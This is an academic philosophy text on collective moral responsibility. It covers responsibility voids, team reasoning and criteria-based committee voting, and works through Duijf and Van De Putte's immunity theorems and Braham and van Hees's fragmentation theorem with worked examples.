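Duijf asked in 2018 whether a group can be morally responsible for an outcome when no member is. This is a narrower idea of a void, because it also requires the group to be responsible. Duijf argued that competitive decision problems contain no such voids, but cooperative ones can.

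The distinction rests on the theory of team reasoning. Someone who reasons individually asks, "What should I do, given what the others will probably do?", while someone who reasons as a member of a team asks, "What should we do?" and then does their part. *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) formalizes this by having the members adopt a team utility function, which gives each combination of choices a single score, and look for the combination that scores highest.

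For the farmers, that combination is everybody sowing early, so a farmer who reasons this way knows to sow early. Ordinary individual reasoning doesn't settle the choice, because sowing late is the sensible response to neighbours who sow late. Team reasoning doesn't make it any safer to sow early alone, though, so a farmer who doubts that the others are reasoning as a team is again unsure when to sow.

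Team reasoning helps less with Ruth and Paul. Meeting at the station and meeting at the café have equal scores, so the team has two best plans. Ruth does her part in one and Paul does his part in the other, so neither plan is carried out. If the station had a warm waiting room and both friends preferred to meet there, the team would have one best plan, and Paul would have failed to do his part by going to the café. The three tests would still give the same results, because the waiting room doesn't change which choices lead to a meeting.

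According to Duijf, whether a void can arise in a cooperative problem depends on what the group is uncertain about. Under external uncertainty, the members don't know some fact about the world, such as whether the trains are running. Under coordination uncertainty, they don't know which of several good plans the others will follow. Ruth and Paul have only coordination uncertainty.

External uncertainty on its own seems less likely to produce a void. Suppose a team has one best plan given what it knows. If the team does not carry out the plan, at least one member departed from it and can be asked why. If everyone follows the plan and a cancelled train ruins it, neither the members nor the team did anything wrong. But uncertainty about the trains may leave a team with two equally reasonable plans, and then the members have to coordinate.

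A penalty kick in football shows why the aims matter. The striker shoots left or right, and the goalkeeper dives left or right. Suppose for simplicity that the striker scores if and only if they choose different sides. This is Ruth and Paul's table with new labels. If each player thinks the other equally likely to choose either side, then neither is responsible for the goal by any of the three tests, even though the striker was trying to score it. This result is strange, and it arises because the tests depend on people's options and beliefs but not on their aims. There is no void in Duijf's sense, because the striker and the goalkeeper have no joint plan that they could have failed to carry out as a pair.

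*Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* objects that the team approach is too general. If an outcome can't be improved for one person without making it worse for another, one can invent a team utility function that justifies it. So if Ruth preferred the café and Paul the station, they could disagree about which of them had let the team down.

It is also questionable whether the pair is responsible for missing each other. Together, Ruth and Paul could bring about any outcome in the table, as Braham and van Hees note about coordination games in general. But without a way to talk, their ability to meet looks rather like the ability of someone who doesn't know a safe's combination to open it, in the sense that there are numbers they could dial.

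### Harm without anyone at fault

Those who believe in group responsibility often argue that without it, some wrongs go unanswered. Szigeti (2014), in *Are Individualist Accounts of Collective Responsibility Morally Deficient?*, disagrees, arguing that when a harm results from culpable wrongdoing by individuals, holding them responsible is the way to redress it. A harm without culpable wrongdoing may still call for redress, but not because anyone is responsible for it.

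Szigeti's example is a tenure committee with the same pattern of votes as Pettit's. If the committee votes on each criterion, the candidate, Ms Borderline, gets tenure, and her rival Ms Secondbest can complain that no member was in favour. If it votes directly on tenure, Ms Borderline can complain that a majority found her good enough on every criterion. Szigeti uses List and Pettit's theorem to argue that no procedure can rule out such complaints. We are reluctant to blame people when all their options were equally open to blame, so neither the members nor the committee is culpable.

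The losing candidate may still deserve something, because the result depended on a factor unrelated to her merits, as it would in a coin toss. Szigeti suggests repeating the procedure with more criteria or more members, giving Ms Borderline another chance a year later, or creating a second post for Ms Secondbest.

Even if every procedure is open to complaint, it does not follow that every procedure is equally culpable. The theorem shows that every rule has trouble with some possible set of judgements, but not that the complaints are equally strong in a particular case. When all the members oppose a pay cut, a worker who loses money through a vote on criteria seems to have a better complaint than a manager who loses a safety device through a direct vote, at least if the danger is slight. Szigeti discusses reasons for preferring one procedure to another, such as how well it tracks the truth,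 but sets them aside as irrelevant to the paradox.

Szigeti limits the argument to cases like the tenure committee, but it extends naturally to Ruth and Paul, at least from the moment they set out. Neither had a better venue to choose, so neither did wrong by choosing as they did.

Whether this position denies voids depends on the definition of a void. Szigeti denies that a group can be responsible when none of its members is, so on this view there are no voids in Duijf's sense. In the broader sense, a void is an outcome for which no individual is responsible, and Szigeti accepts that such outcomes exist. Szigeti does not treat them as harmless, since the people who suffer them may have a claim to redress, but rejects the idea that the absence of a responsible person is a moral loss on top of the harm.

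That view is reasonable for the missed appointment, but it is harder to accept when the victims want more than compensation. Da Silva links responsibility gaps to the understandable desire for somebody to be sanctioned or to apologise, and a second chance at tenure does not satisfy that desire. Szigeti can answer that the desire is sometimes misplaced, as it would be after an earthquake. If nobody did anything wrong, anyone who apologised would be pretending to be at fault out of politeness.

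The more practical difficulty is deciding who should provide the redress. A university can reopen a tenure case because it has the authority and the money. Szigeti says that people often have a duty to repair a harm because of their role in an organised group, even when they were not culpable. The farmers of Palanpur have no such organisation, so there may be nobody in particular to claim redress from.

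### Should they have arranged a place?

Ruth and Paul "forgot to discuss the meeting place", which sounds like somebody's mistake. Suppose they spoke on the phone that morning, and either could have settled the matter by naming a place. Enlarging the table to include the phone call removes the void. Naming a place would have guaranteed a meeting whatever the other friend did, so both friends are responsible under the guarantee test. Naming a place also dominates saying nothing, which leaves the meeting to luck unless the other friend names one.

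The probability test gives the same result. Suppose Ruth thought there was an even chance that Paul would name a place. If she says nothing, her silence is a cause of a missed meeting only if Paul is also silent and they then choose different venues, which has a probability of 1/4. Her silence therefore has an avoidance potential of 3/4, compared with 1 for naming a place. The same is true of Paul. This is diffusion of responsibility, as with the two factories on the river.

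*Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* (2020) similarly argues that voters are more responsible if they could have learned the likely consequences of the options but failed to. On this approach, uncertainty excuses people less when they could have reduced it.

But forgetting to name a place is different from deciding not to name one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, philosophers who require awareness for blame tend to define ignorance as a lack of true belief. Ruth and Paul may have had no belief during the phone call about whether they had fixed a place, so they would count as ignorant on this definition. If blame requires awareness of what one is failing to do, they have an excuse, unless they had knowingly taken an earlier risk, such as ignoring a reminder. They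 have no excuse if blame requires only that they could and should have noticed that they hadn't fixed a place.

The second view seems better here, because otherwise the least attentive people would have the best excuses. It also lets blame depend on the stakes. Forgetting to agree on a place to meet for coffee is a small lapse that a friend should forgive, but the same lapse is negligent when one friend is bringing the other's medicine, because one could reasonably demand more care.

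Szigeti argues against tracing responsibility backwards in this way, but the argument works only for the committee. Some individualists blame the people who adopted the committee's voting rule. Szigeti answers that these people had no faultless rule to adopt, so even perfect foresight would not have helped them. Ruth and Paul did have a faultless alternative that would have taken only one sentence. Szigeti also accepts that people who set up a procedure to escape blame are individually culpable for doing so. An earlier choice can therefore make someone responsible for a later void if a better choice was available at the time.

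Not every coordination failure has such a history. Suppose Ruth and Paul had agreed to meet at a museum, arrived to find that a fire had closed the whole street, and could not get a phone signal. Each then had to guess whether the other would go to the station or the café. They could have agreed on a fallback, and on a second in case the first was closed, but at some point no one can reasonably expect people meeting for coffee to plan further. If they had planned as much as could reasonably be expected, the void remains under all three tests, no matter how far back we trace the events.

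The farmers' case is less clear. Naming a date is not enough, because each farmer needs some assurance that the others will sow on that day, and the sharecropper told Bowles that they did not know how to arrange it. A farmer who never tried to organise the neighbours may have missed an eligible option, or may have had good reason to think it hopeless. Someone outside the village, such as a landowner or a local official, might have had a much easier option, such as offering to replace any seed that early sowers lost to the birds. A larger table that included that person might show that somebody was responsible for the poor harvests after all.

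## The farm-policy committee whose criteria interact

Members of Pettit's pay-cut committee could always safely vote no on everything. Duijf and Van De Putte describe a committee whose members, like Ruth and Paul, have no choice that is safe whatever the others do. A government asks three experts whether to introduce a farm policy. They decide three questions by separate majority votes: whether the policy will create significant inequality among farmers, whether it will produce a food surplus, and whether the country needs a surplus. The committee adopts the policy if it finds no significant inequality and gives the same answer to the other two questions, so that the country gets a surplus if and only if it needs one.

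A ballot has the form (inequality, surplus, need), with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The committee adopts the policy for (0,1,1) and (0,0,0) and rejects it for the other six combinations.

All three experts vote (0,1,0), meaning that the policy creates no inequality but produces a surplus that nobody needs. The committee rejects the policy. Suppose the next harvest fails, and people whom the surplus would have fed go hungry. Under the dominance test, no expert is responsible for the rejection, even if all eight ballots, including insincere ones, are eligible.

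### Why no other ballot is better

To dominate (0,1,0), another ballot would have to save the policy in every situation where (0,1,0) would, and in at least one more. Duijf and Van De Putte use two situations that an expert might face to show that no ballot does this.

| The two colleagues vote | Expert votes (0,1,0) | Expert votes (0,0,0) | Expert votes (0,1,1) | Expert votes (0,0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
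| **(0,1,1) and (0,0,1)** | adopt | reject | adopt | reject |
| **(0,0,0) and (0,0,1)** | adopt | adopt | reject | reject |

In the top row, the colleagues agree that there is a need but disagree about whether the policy will produce a surplus. The expert has the deciding vote on the surplus, and only a yes saves the policy. In the bottom row, the colleagues agree that there will be no surplus but disagree about the need, and only a no on need saves the policy. The ballot (0,1,0) contains both answers, and each of the other three ballots in the table fails at least once.

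That leaves the four ballots that report inequality. Both pairs of colleagues deny it, so (1,0,0), (1,1,1) and (1,0,1) fail in the same places as the same ballots with an initial 0. The ballot (1,1,0) does as well as (0,1,0) in both rows, but it never does better, because reporting inequality can only help defeat the policy.

The committee also has a void under the guarantee test, since two colleagues who report inequality can defeat the policy whatever the third expert does. Speaking in turn removed the void under this test for the pay-cut committee, but it doesn't do so here. After A announces (0,1,0), B can vote (0,1,1) so that the policy can still pass, but C can then defeat it by denying the need. If B also votes (0,1,0), C can no longer affect the outcome.

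Speaking in turn does change the result under the dominance test. B's ballot made the rejection certain. If B had submitted (0,1,1) instead, C could still have saved the policy. B is therefore responsible, while A and C are not.

### Criteria that count in both directions

The farm committee uses what Duijf and Van De Putte call a criteria-based decision procedure. Such a procedure has at least three members, a set of yes-or-no criteria, and a threshold for each criterion. The group's answer to a criterion is 1 if enough members answer 1 to reach the threshold. A decision function *f* then turns the group's answers into one of two or more possible decisions. On the farm committee every threshold is 2.

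A criterion contributes positively to a decision *d* if switching it from 0 to 1 changes the decision to *d* for some answers to the other criteria. It contributes negatively if switching it from 1 to 0 changes the decision to *d* for some answers to the others. A contribution is *strict* if it goes in only one direction and *non-strict* if it goes in both.

Inequality contributes strictly to rejecting the farm policy, because finding inequality can cause a rejection but never prevent one. The surplus and need each contribute non-strictly, because each can cause or prevent a rejection depending on the other. If the country has no need, switching the surplus from 0 to 1 turns an adoption at (0,0,0) into a rejection at (0,1,0), but if there is a need, it turns a rejection at (0,0,1) into an adoption at (0,1,1).

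Each strict criterion has a "right value" for avoiding *d*, which is 0 if the criterion contributes positively to *d* and 1 if it contributes negatively. A ballot is right for avoiding *d* if it gives every strict criterion its right value, whatever it gives the others. Duijf and Van De Putte prove that these are exactly the ballots that no other ballot dominates. For avoiding a rejection, only inequality has a right value, which is 0, so all four ballots that begin with 0 are right. Only an expert who reports inequality can therefore be responsible for a rejection under the dominance test.

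Duijf and Van De Putte leave the question of how often voids occur to future work, but suggest starting from the assumption that all combinations of ballots are equally likely. Under that assumption, all three experts deny inequality with a probability of 1/8, and in half of those cases the other two answers don't match, so one vote in 16 ends in a void. The committee rejects the policy in three votes out of four, so one rejection in 12 is a void.

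Real experts don't vote at random, so the true share of responsibility voids could be much higher. For example, if the policy plainly creates no inequality and everyone says so, every rejection is a void.

### Which procedures can produce a void

Let Right(*d*) be the set of ballots that are right for avoiding *d*, and let Support(*d*) be the set of group answers that *f* turns into *d*. Duijf and Van De Putte's Theorem 3 is that a procedure is immune to voids with respect to *d* if and only if

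Right(*d*) ∩ Support(*d*) = ∅.

In words, the condition is that no ballot that is right for avoiding *d* would lead to *d* if it were the group's answer. If some ballot violates this condition, every member can cast it, and the group then decides on *d* with nobody responsible. The experts did this with (0,1,0). If the condition holds and every member casts a right ballot, the members agree on every strict criterion, so the group's answers are also right and the decision is not *d*. So when the condition holds, the group can decide on *d* only if some member casts a ballot that is not right.

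Theorem 4 gives the same condition in terms of shape. Put the eight possible opinions at the corners of a cube, so that each edge joins two opinions that differ on one criterion. Fixing the answers to some criteria and leaving the others free picks out a corner, an edge, a face or the whole cube, and Duijf and Van De Putte call any of these an affine subset. Let *X* be the set of opinions that do not support *d*. An affine core of *X* is an affine subset *K* inside *X* such that from every opinion in *X* one can walk to some opinion in *K* without leaving *X*, switching only the criteria on which the two differ, in any order. A procedure is immune to voids with respect to *d* if and only if

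{*O* : *f*(*O*) ≠ *d*} has an affine core.

For the pay-cut committee, where *d* is approval, *X* contains every corner except (1,1,1). The single corner (0,0,0) is a core, because changing yes answers to no never leads to an approval.

For the farm committee, with *d* as rejection, *X* contains only (0,0,0) and (0,1,1). These are diagonally opposite corners of one face of the cube, and every route between them passes through (0,1,0) or (0,0,1), where the committee rejects the policy. So *X* has no core, and a responsibility void can occur in the committee.

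If *d* is adoption instead, *X* contains the six other corners, and the face on which inequality is 1 is a core. From any opinion in *X*, setting or keeping inequality at 1 never leads to adoption. So if the committee adopts a policy that ruins farmers, somebody is responsible for adopting it. Duijf and Van De Putte point out that a designer may care more about voids for one decision, adoption or rejection, than for the other. A ministry that fears rash policies more than missed opportunities might be content with this procedure.

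Theorem 5 gives a simpler sufficient condition. Let Mixed(*d*) be the set of criteria that contribute to *d* in both directions. Then

Mixed(*d*) = ∅ implies that the procedure is immune to voids with respect to *d*.

The proof starts from any group opinion that does not lead to *d*. One must exist because the procedure allows at least two decisions. We then switch the criteria, one at a time, to the values that are right for avoiding *d*. Each criterion counts in only one direction, so no such switch can bring about *d*, and the final opinion is a right one that does not lead to *d*. Any other right opinion differs from it only on criteria that make no difference to *d*, so no right opinion leads to *d*. The claim then follows from Theorem 3. It covers the pay-cut committee and most ordinary checklists.

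The condition is not necessary. Suppose a department always hires candidates who are good at both research and teaching, and never those who are good at neither. It hires a good teacher who is weak at research only if the candidate wants to teach a lot, and a good researcher who is weak at teaching only if the candidate does not. Wanting to teach a lot then counts for some candidates and against others. But a member who wants to avoid a hiring can still deny that the candidate is good at either research or teaching, and if every member does so, the department doesn't hire. The criterion that changes direction doesn't create a responsibility void here because the other two can determine the outcome without it.

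### A verdict that nobody can be responsible for

Some committees can discuss a case at a meeting instead of accepting or rejecting it outright. Duijf and Van De Putte imagine one that invites any job candidate who meets all three criteria, turns away any who meets none, and discusses the rest. They note that chairs of scientific conferences often sort papers in a similar way.

On any criterion, one more yes can move a candidate from rejection to "discuss" or from "discuss" to an invitation. This means neither yes nor no is the right vote for avoiding "discuss". No ballot is wrong, so nobody can be responsible for that verdict under the dominance test. On the farm committee a rejection is only sometimes a void, but here every "discuss" is one, however the members voted. Rejections and invitations here are never voids. If a good candidate takes another job while waiting for the meeting, no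 member's ballot is to blame for the delay.

Someone who objects to voids might also worry about near-voids, such as an outcome for which only one member of a hundred-member assembly is responsible. Duijf and Van De Putte call an outcome a majoritarian responsibility void if the members responsible for it do not form a majority. They prove that when simple majorities decide the criteria, any procedure immune to ordinary voids is also immune to majoritarian ones.

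The reason is that a majority can decide the group's answer on every criterion. If most members cast ballots that were right for avoiding *d*, the group's answers would be right on every strict criterion, and an immune procedure would not produce *d*. So when an immune procedure does produce *d* in a committee with an odd number of members, more than half of them are responsible for it. At least two members of the pay-cut committee are therefore responsible for any approval. This result does not determine how much blame each of them deserves.

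### Giving the experts some idea of how the others will vote

Duijf and Van De Putte's dominance test assumes that a voter knows nothing about how the others will vote. A ballot therefore fails to dominate another if it does worse in even one situation, however unlikely.

The two colleagues can vote in 8 × 8 = 64 ways. In 18 of them, (0,0,0) would save the policy and (0,1,0) would not. The reverse is true in only 6. Because of those 6 combinations, an expert who votes (0,1,0) escapes the charge that (0,0,0) was a better ballot.

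The probability test gives a different result. Neither Braham and van Hees nor Duijf and Van De Putte make the following calculation, but it follows from their definitions. Suppose an expert treats each of the colleagues' answers as an independent coin toss. As on the pay-cut committee, each of the group's answers then matches the expert's own with probability 3/4. With (0,0,0), the chance of adoption is therefore

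(3/4 × 3/4 × 3/4) + (3/4 × 1/4 × 1/4) = 30/64 = 15/32,

where the first term is the chance that the group's answers are (0,0,0) and the second is the chance that they are (0,1,1). With (0,1,0), the two terms are both 9/64, and the chance of adoption is 9/32.

The avoidance potential is higher than the chance of adoption because, as with the pay cut, a ballot is not always a cause of the harmful outcome when that outcome occurs. The table sorts the 64 combinations for each ballot.

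| Expert's ballot | Committee adopts | Committee rejects, ballot not a cause | Committee rejects, ballot a cause | Avoidance potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) or (0,1,1) | 30 | 22 | 12 | 52/64 = 13/16 |
| (0,1,0) or (0,0,1) | 18 | 12 | 34 | 30/64 = 15/32 |
| (1,0,0) or (1,1,1) | 10 | 2 | 52 | 12/64 = 3/16 |
| (1,1,0) or (1,0,1) | 6 | 1 | 57 | 7/64 |

When all three experts vote (0,1,0), any two ballots are enough for a rejection but one alone is not, so each ballot is a cause. Each expert also had an alternative with an avoidance potential of 13/16 instead of 15/32, so all three are responsible under the probability test.

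With these beliefs, the committee can't produce a void. Ballots of (0,0,0) and (0,1,1) alone are never enough for a rejection. Any minimal set of ballots that is enough must therefore include some other ballot, and the person who cast it was a cause of the rejection and had a better option.

The voids for "discuss" also disappear if members treat each other's answers as coin tosses. Answering all three questions the same way then gives a member an avoidance potential of 46/64 for that verdict, compared with 19/64 for a mixed ballot. So the members whose mixed ballots helped cause the delay are responsible for it.

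### Which expectations bring the void back

Treating every answer as a coin toss is a strong assumption, and other beliefs lead to other verdicts. Suppose each expert expects no colleague to report inequality, and thinks that each colleague will independently say yes on need with a probability of 80 per cent and yes on the surplus with a probability of 20 per cent. The colleagues then seem likely to vote (0,0,1), which would defeat the policy. An expert who wants to save it should vote no on need and yes on the surplus, hoping to change exactly one of the group's answers.

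With these beliefs, (0,1,0) has an avoidance potential of about 87 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for (0,0,0) or (0,1,1). If all three experts hold these beliefs and vote (0,1,0), there is again a void, with nobody responsible. The same kind of void arises when Ruth and Paul each act on a 60 per cent guess and end up in different places.

The directors who released waste into a river could safely have voted no, but when criteria interact, even a well-informed and conscientious member may have to guess how to vote.

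But the beliefs that bring back the void are odd for experts who have read the same reports. An expert whose honest opinion is (0,1,0) would normally expect colleagues to lean the same way. If we reverse the odds, so that each colleague probably says yes on the surplus and no on need, the avoidance potential of (0,1,0) is only 8 per cent, while that of (0,0,1) is 87 per cent. All three experts are then responsible, and by a wider margin than with the coin tosses. I therefore expect this void to be rare under the probability test in panels whose members know one another's views.

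*Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* argues that beliefs about what other people will do cannot justify a choice, because other people have free will. On this view, an expert could not defend a vote by saying, "I thought my colleagues would vote the other way."

The same paper shows how hard it is to do without those beliefs. It considers elections with one undesirable candidate and several acceptable ones, in which a voter doesn't know which acceptable candidate to support. Suppose a voter's responsibility depends on the risk they took that a different ballot would have kept the undesirable candidate out. Then a single voter in a large electorate is fully responsible however they vote. If responsibility depends only on how far that risk exceeds the smallest risk anyone could have taken, the voter is never responsible. The same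 two extremes arise for the farm experts, because whichever ballot an expert casts, a different one might have saved the policy. Neither measure distinguishes a careful expert from a careless one, so it seems better to take reasonable beliefs into account and argue about which ones are reasonable.

### Three people who got what they voted for

Pettit's committee approved something that every member opposed, whereas the farm committee's rejection of the policy followed from each expert's own answers. Under the dominance test, each expert still "maximally avoided" the rejection, even though all of them thought it correct. The test ignores their aims, as it did with the penalty kick.

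The void also depends on how the government worded the ballot. Suppose it had combined the last two questions into one: "Will the policy give the country the surplus it needs, or no surplus if it needs none?" The committee would adopt the policy if the answers were no on inequality and yes on the combined question. A yes on inequality could then only count against the policy, and a yes on the combined question only for it, so by Theorem 5 no void could occur. The same experts with the same opinions would have answered no on the combined question, and all three would be responsible for the rejection, because voting yes would have been a better way to avoid it.

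A defender of the dominance test can reply that the new wording gives the experts a way to vote that clearly supports adoption, which they lacked before. With separate questions, an expert who wanted to save the policy had to guess what the others would say. That is a good reason to excuse an expert who tried to save the policy and failed. It is a much weaker reason to excuse experts who examined the question of need, got it wrong and would have rejected the policy under either wording. Some of them may have been careless about the harvest forecasts, regardless of how the ballot was worded.

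Changing the ballot can also help in the elections with several acceptable candidates. Under approval voting, which lets people vote for as many candidates as they like, voting for everyone except the undesirable candidate is a dominant way to oppose that candidate. But with a combined question for the farm committee, the government would learn that the policy doesn't match the country's needs without learning whether the experts doubted the surplus or the need for it. It may want to know which when it drafts the next policy.

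### How common interacting criteria are

Criteria interact whenever a decision depends on whether two things fit each other. A strong drug helps a patient who has the disease and harms one who doesn't. A new reservoir is worth building in a district that lacks water but is a waste of money in one that has plenty. One AI developer's caution may reduce a danger or have no effect, depending on what its rival does. Duijf and Van De Putte connect this to a debate in moral philosophy between atomists, who think a consideration always counts in the same direction, and holists, who think its direction can depend on the context. If the holists are right, we should expect criteria to interact in many decisions.

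There are 254 rules for turning three yes-or-no answers into a yes-or-no decision, leaving out the two that ignore the answers. In 102 of them, no criterion changes direction, so a void cannot arise. Another 24 have a criterion that changes direction but are immune by Theorem 3, and all of these are built like the hiring rule that depends on a wish to teach. The remaining 128, slightly more than half, can produce a void for at least one decision. With four criteria, more than 96 per cent of rules have at least one criterion that changes direction.

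But committees don't choose their rules at random. Most checklists consist of standards for a proposal to meet, and meeting another standard rarely counts against it. People who write checklists also tend to put criteria that interact into a single question, such as "Is the treatment suitable for this patient?" The procedures most at risk are probably those that deliberately split a question of fit between specialists, so that engineers estimate what a reservoir would supply and economists estimate what the district needs. "Discuss" and similar outcomes, such as "defer" and "revise and resubmit", may be the most common case.

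### Thresholds and small groups

The theorems cover only committees in which each threshold is at least 2 and at most one less than the number of members, so that a lone dissenter can never settle a criterion. This excludes two-person committees, juries that must be unanimous, and safety panels on which one member's alarm is enough.

The restriction matters because of how Duijf and Van De Putte prove that two ballots are incomparable. They construct a situation in which the other members agree on every criterion except one and leave that one for the voter to decide. If one vote can settle a criterion by itself, such a situation may not exist.

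Duijf and Van De Putte give an example with two criteria and a threshold of 1 for each, so one yes vote is enough to meet a criterion. The group adopts a proposal if it meets both criteria (1,1) or neither (0,0), and rejects it otherwise. Meeting either criterion can therefore count for or against adoption, depending on the other, which would normally leave the group open to a void. But any member can guarantee adoption by voting yes on both criteria, so a member who casts any other ballot is responsible for a rejection, and there is no void. The conditions in Theorems 3 and 4 are therefore not necessary for immunity when such thresholds are allowed, and Duijf and Van De Putte leave open whether they are still sufficient.

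The same change would remove the void from the farm committee. If one yes were enough to establish a surplus or a need, an expert who voted (0,1,1) would get the policy approved unless both colleagues reported inequality, and then no ballot could get it approved. Voting (0,1,1) would dominate voting (0,1,0), and all three experts would be responsible for the rejection under the dominance test.

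## The hiring vote in which members are responsible for different things

The pay-cut and farm committees each chose between two options, so the only question was who was responsible for the choice they made. When there are three or more possible outcomes, each outcome has several features, and responsibility can fragment, with different members responsible for different features. Braham and van Hees illustrate this with an economics department that has to hire one of three candidates.

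Ben and Charlie are men, and Alice is a woman. Ben and Alice are social choice theorists, who study voting and other ways of combining people's preferences, while Charlie is an econometrician. The candidate with the most votes gets the job, and the chair's vote breaks any tie. In the simplest version, the committee has three members. One votes for Alice, another for Charlie and the chair for Ben, so Ben gets the job.

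Braham and van Hees apply the probability test to each feature separately. Alice's supporter is responsible for the hiring of a social choice theorist, because the vote for Alice helped create the tie that gave Ben the job, and a vote for Charlie would have been less likely to get a theorist hired. But Alice's supporter is not responsible for the hiring of a man, since voting for Alice was the best way to avoid it. Charlie's supporter is responsible for the hiring of a man, but not of a social choice theorist. Only the chair is responsible for every feature, including the choice of Ben in particular.

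These verdicts depend on what the members believed, which Braham and van Hees do not specify. The verdicts hold if each member thought each colleague was equally likely to vote for any candidate. The two colleagues' votes then form nine equally likely pairs, which give each of the member's possible ballots the following avoidance potentials.

| Ballot | Ben gets the job | A social choice theorist gets the job | A man gets the job |
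|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice's supporter** | 8/9 (best available) | 2/9 | 1 (best available) |
| **Charlie's supporter** | 8/9 (best available) | 1 (best available) | 2/9 |
| **Chair** | 2/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 |

Alice's supporter helped cause the choice of Ben, because a vote for Charlie would have given Charlie the job. But a member with no idea how the others would vote could not improve on 8/9. If Alice's supporter had known that the third member favoured Charlie, voting for Charlie would have been the better way to keep Ben out, and Alice's supporter would have been responsible for the choice of Ben too.

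Fragmentation can occur with or without diffusion of responsibility. If all three members vote for Ben, each is responsible for every feature of the outcome, so responsibility is as diffused as possible but not fragmented.

### The theorem

Let *X* be the set of possible outcomes. A feature is a set *A* of outcomes that is neither empty nor the whole of *X*, and an outcome has the feature if it belongs to *A*. For example, "a man gets the job" is the set {Ben, Charlie}. A play *s* is one combination of everybody's choices, and π(*s*) is its outcome. Braham and van Hees define three properties of a mechanism, taken together with people's beliefs about one another:

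- It is **complete** if, for every play *s* and every feature *A* that contains π(*s*), at least one person is responsible for *A*.
- It is **uniform** if, in every play, all the people who are responsible for anything are responsible for exactly the same features.
- It is **dictatorial** if there is a person who has, for every outcome *x* in *X*, an option that produces *x* whatever the others do.

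A complete mechanism never leaves a void, and a uniform one never fragments responsibility. The theorem is that, with at least three outcomes,

complete and uniform ⇒ dictatorial.

The theorem would be false if there were only two outcomes. When three directors vote by majority on whether to release waste, no director is a dictator. Each outcome has only one feature, so responsibility cannot fragment. There is no void either, because everyone on the winning side is responsible, provided that they thought their vote might matter.

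### How the proof works

A person *backs* an outcome *x* if they choose the option most likely to be a cause of *x*. Braham and van Hees make one assumption about beliefs, called regularity, which is that backing *x* is also the best way to avoid being a cause of "not *x*", the feature that every other outcome shares. The proof also uses the converse, that anyone who chooses an option that is best for avoiding being a cause of "not *x*" backs *x*.

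In every play of a complete mechanism, somebody is responsible for each feature of the outcome. If the mechanism is also uniform, anyone responsible for one feature is responsible for all of them, so each person is responsible for every feature or for none. Braham and van Hees call this full responsibility. The rest of the proof relies on it, because showing that someone is not responsible for one feature then shows that they are not responsible for any.

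If everybody backs *x*, a procedure without voids must produce *x*. Otherwise "not *x*" would be a feature of the outcome even though everybody had chosen the best option for avoiding it, so nobody would be responsible for it. A coalition is *decisive* for *x* if it gets *x* whenever all its members back *x*, whatever everyone else does. The whole group is therefore decisive for every outcome, and the remaining step is to shrink this coalition to one person.

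The shrinking depends on a lemma. If a coalition *S* backs *x* and gets it, even though everyone outside *S* backs something else, then *S* is decisive for *x*.

To prove the lemma, suppose instead that the outsiders had other choices that would have prevented *x*. If we switch the outsiders one at a time from those choices to the ones they made when *S* got *x*, some outsider *m* makes the last switch that changes the outcome to *x* from some other outcome *v*. After the switch, *m* backs an outcome *y* other than *x*. Backing *y* is the best way to avoid "not *y*", which is a feature of *x*, so *m* is not responsible for that feature. By full responsibility, *m* is then not responsible for anything.

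But *m* is a cause of "not *v*", since *m*'s old choice would have produced *v*. Someone who causes an outcome is not responsible for it only if no other option was better for avoiding it. So *m*'s new option must also be the best for avoiding "not *v*", which means that it backs both *v* and *y*. If *v* and *y* were different, *m* would be what Braham and van Hees call a dummy. Every outcome would then be "not *v*" or "not *y*", so an option that backs both could never make *m* responsible, and all of *m*'s options would therefore be equally good for avoiding any given outcome. The proof can set dummies aside, so *v* must be *y*. By the same reasoning, *m* could have produced only *x* or *y* at that point.

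The proof now needs a third outcome, *z*. If *m* backs *z* instead, the result is still *x* or *y*, so "not *z*" is one of its features. Since *m* chose the best option for avoiding "not *z*", *m* is again not responsible for anything. But *m* could have switched the result between *x* and *y*, so whichever of the two did not happen, *m* is a cause of its not happening. For *m* not to be responsible for that, *m*'s option would have to back *x* or *y* as well as *z*, and only a dummy has such an option. So the outsiders could not have prevented *x* after all.

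Suppose the smallest coalition *S*, without dummies, that is decisive for *x* has at least two members. Let one member, *i*, back *y*, the rest of *S* back *x*, and everyone outside *S* back *z*. The outcome must be *x*, *y* or *z*, since with any other outcome nobody would be responsible for anything.

If the outcome is *x*, then by the lemma *S* without *i* is decisive for *x*, so *S* was not the smallest such coalition. If it is *z*, the outsiders are decisive for *z* while *S* is decisive for *x*, which is impossible because both could use their power at once. So the outcome is *y*, and *i* alone is decisive for *y*.

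Finally, let *i* back *x* and everyone else back *z*. The outcome must be *x* or *z*. It cannot be *z*, because then the others would be decisive for *z* while *i* is decisive for *y*. So the outcome is *x*, and *i* alone is decisive for *x*, which contradicts the assumption that the smallest decisive coalition had two members.

Every outcome therefore has one person who can force it. Two people cannot each have the power to force a different outcome, so the same person can force every outcome and is the dictator.

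### Three wardens and a fire alarm

Braham and van Hees illustrate the theorem with an abstract game whose outcomes are *x*, *y* and *z*. As a concrete version, suppose three wardens hear a fire alarm. Each can order an evacuation (*x*), send for an engineer (*y*) or do nothing (*z*). One order is enough to evacuate the building. If nobody orders an evacuation, one call is enough to bring the engineer. If all three do nothing, nothing happens. Nobody is a dictator, because each warden can force an evacuation but not the other two outcomes. Each is certain that the others will do nothing.

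If all three do nothing, each warden is responsible for the inaction, for the lack of an evacuation and for the lack of an engineer. Ordering an evacuation would have avoided the first two features, and sending for the engineer would have avoided the last. Because all three wardens are responsible for all three features, this play has neither a void nor fragmentation.

As an example of a play with fragmentation, Braham and van Hees suppose that one player chooses *x* while the others choose *z*. They hold the others responsible for the rejection of *y*, which here is the lack of an engineer. This seems to be a mistake by their own definition of a cause. A single order guarantees an evacuation whatever the other wardens do, so their inaction is not a necessary element of any sufficient set. Only the warden who gave the order is responsible for anything, and the play is uniform.

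The wardens are still responsible for different things if one of them sends for the engineer instead. That warden is responsible for every feature of the outcome, while the other two are responsible only for the lack of an evacuation, which either could have ordered. All three are responsible if the building burns down while the engineer is on the way, but only the warden who made the call is responsible if the alarm was false and the engineer sends a large bill.

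### Why accept fragmentation?

Anyone designing a mechanism with three or more outcomes has to give up one of the three properties. Braham and van Hees reject dictatorship. In much of social life, nobody can decide everything. Where one person could, the group would lose the knowledge and representation that wider participation brings, and its other members would lose the chance to take responsibility for their common affairs.

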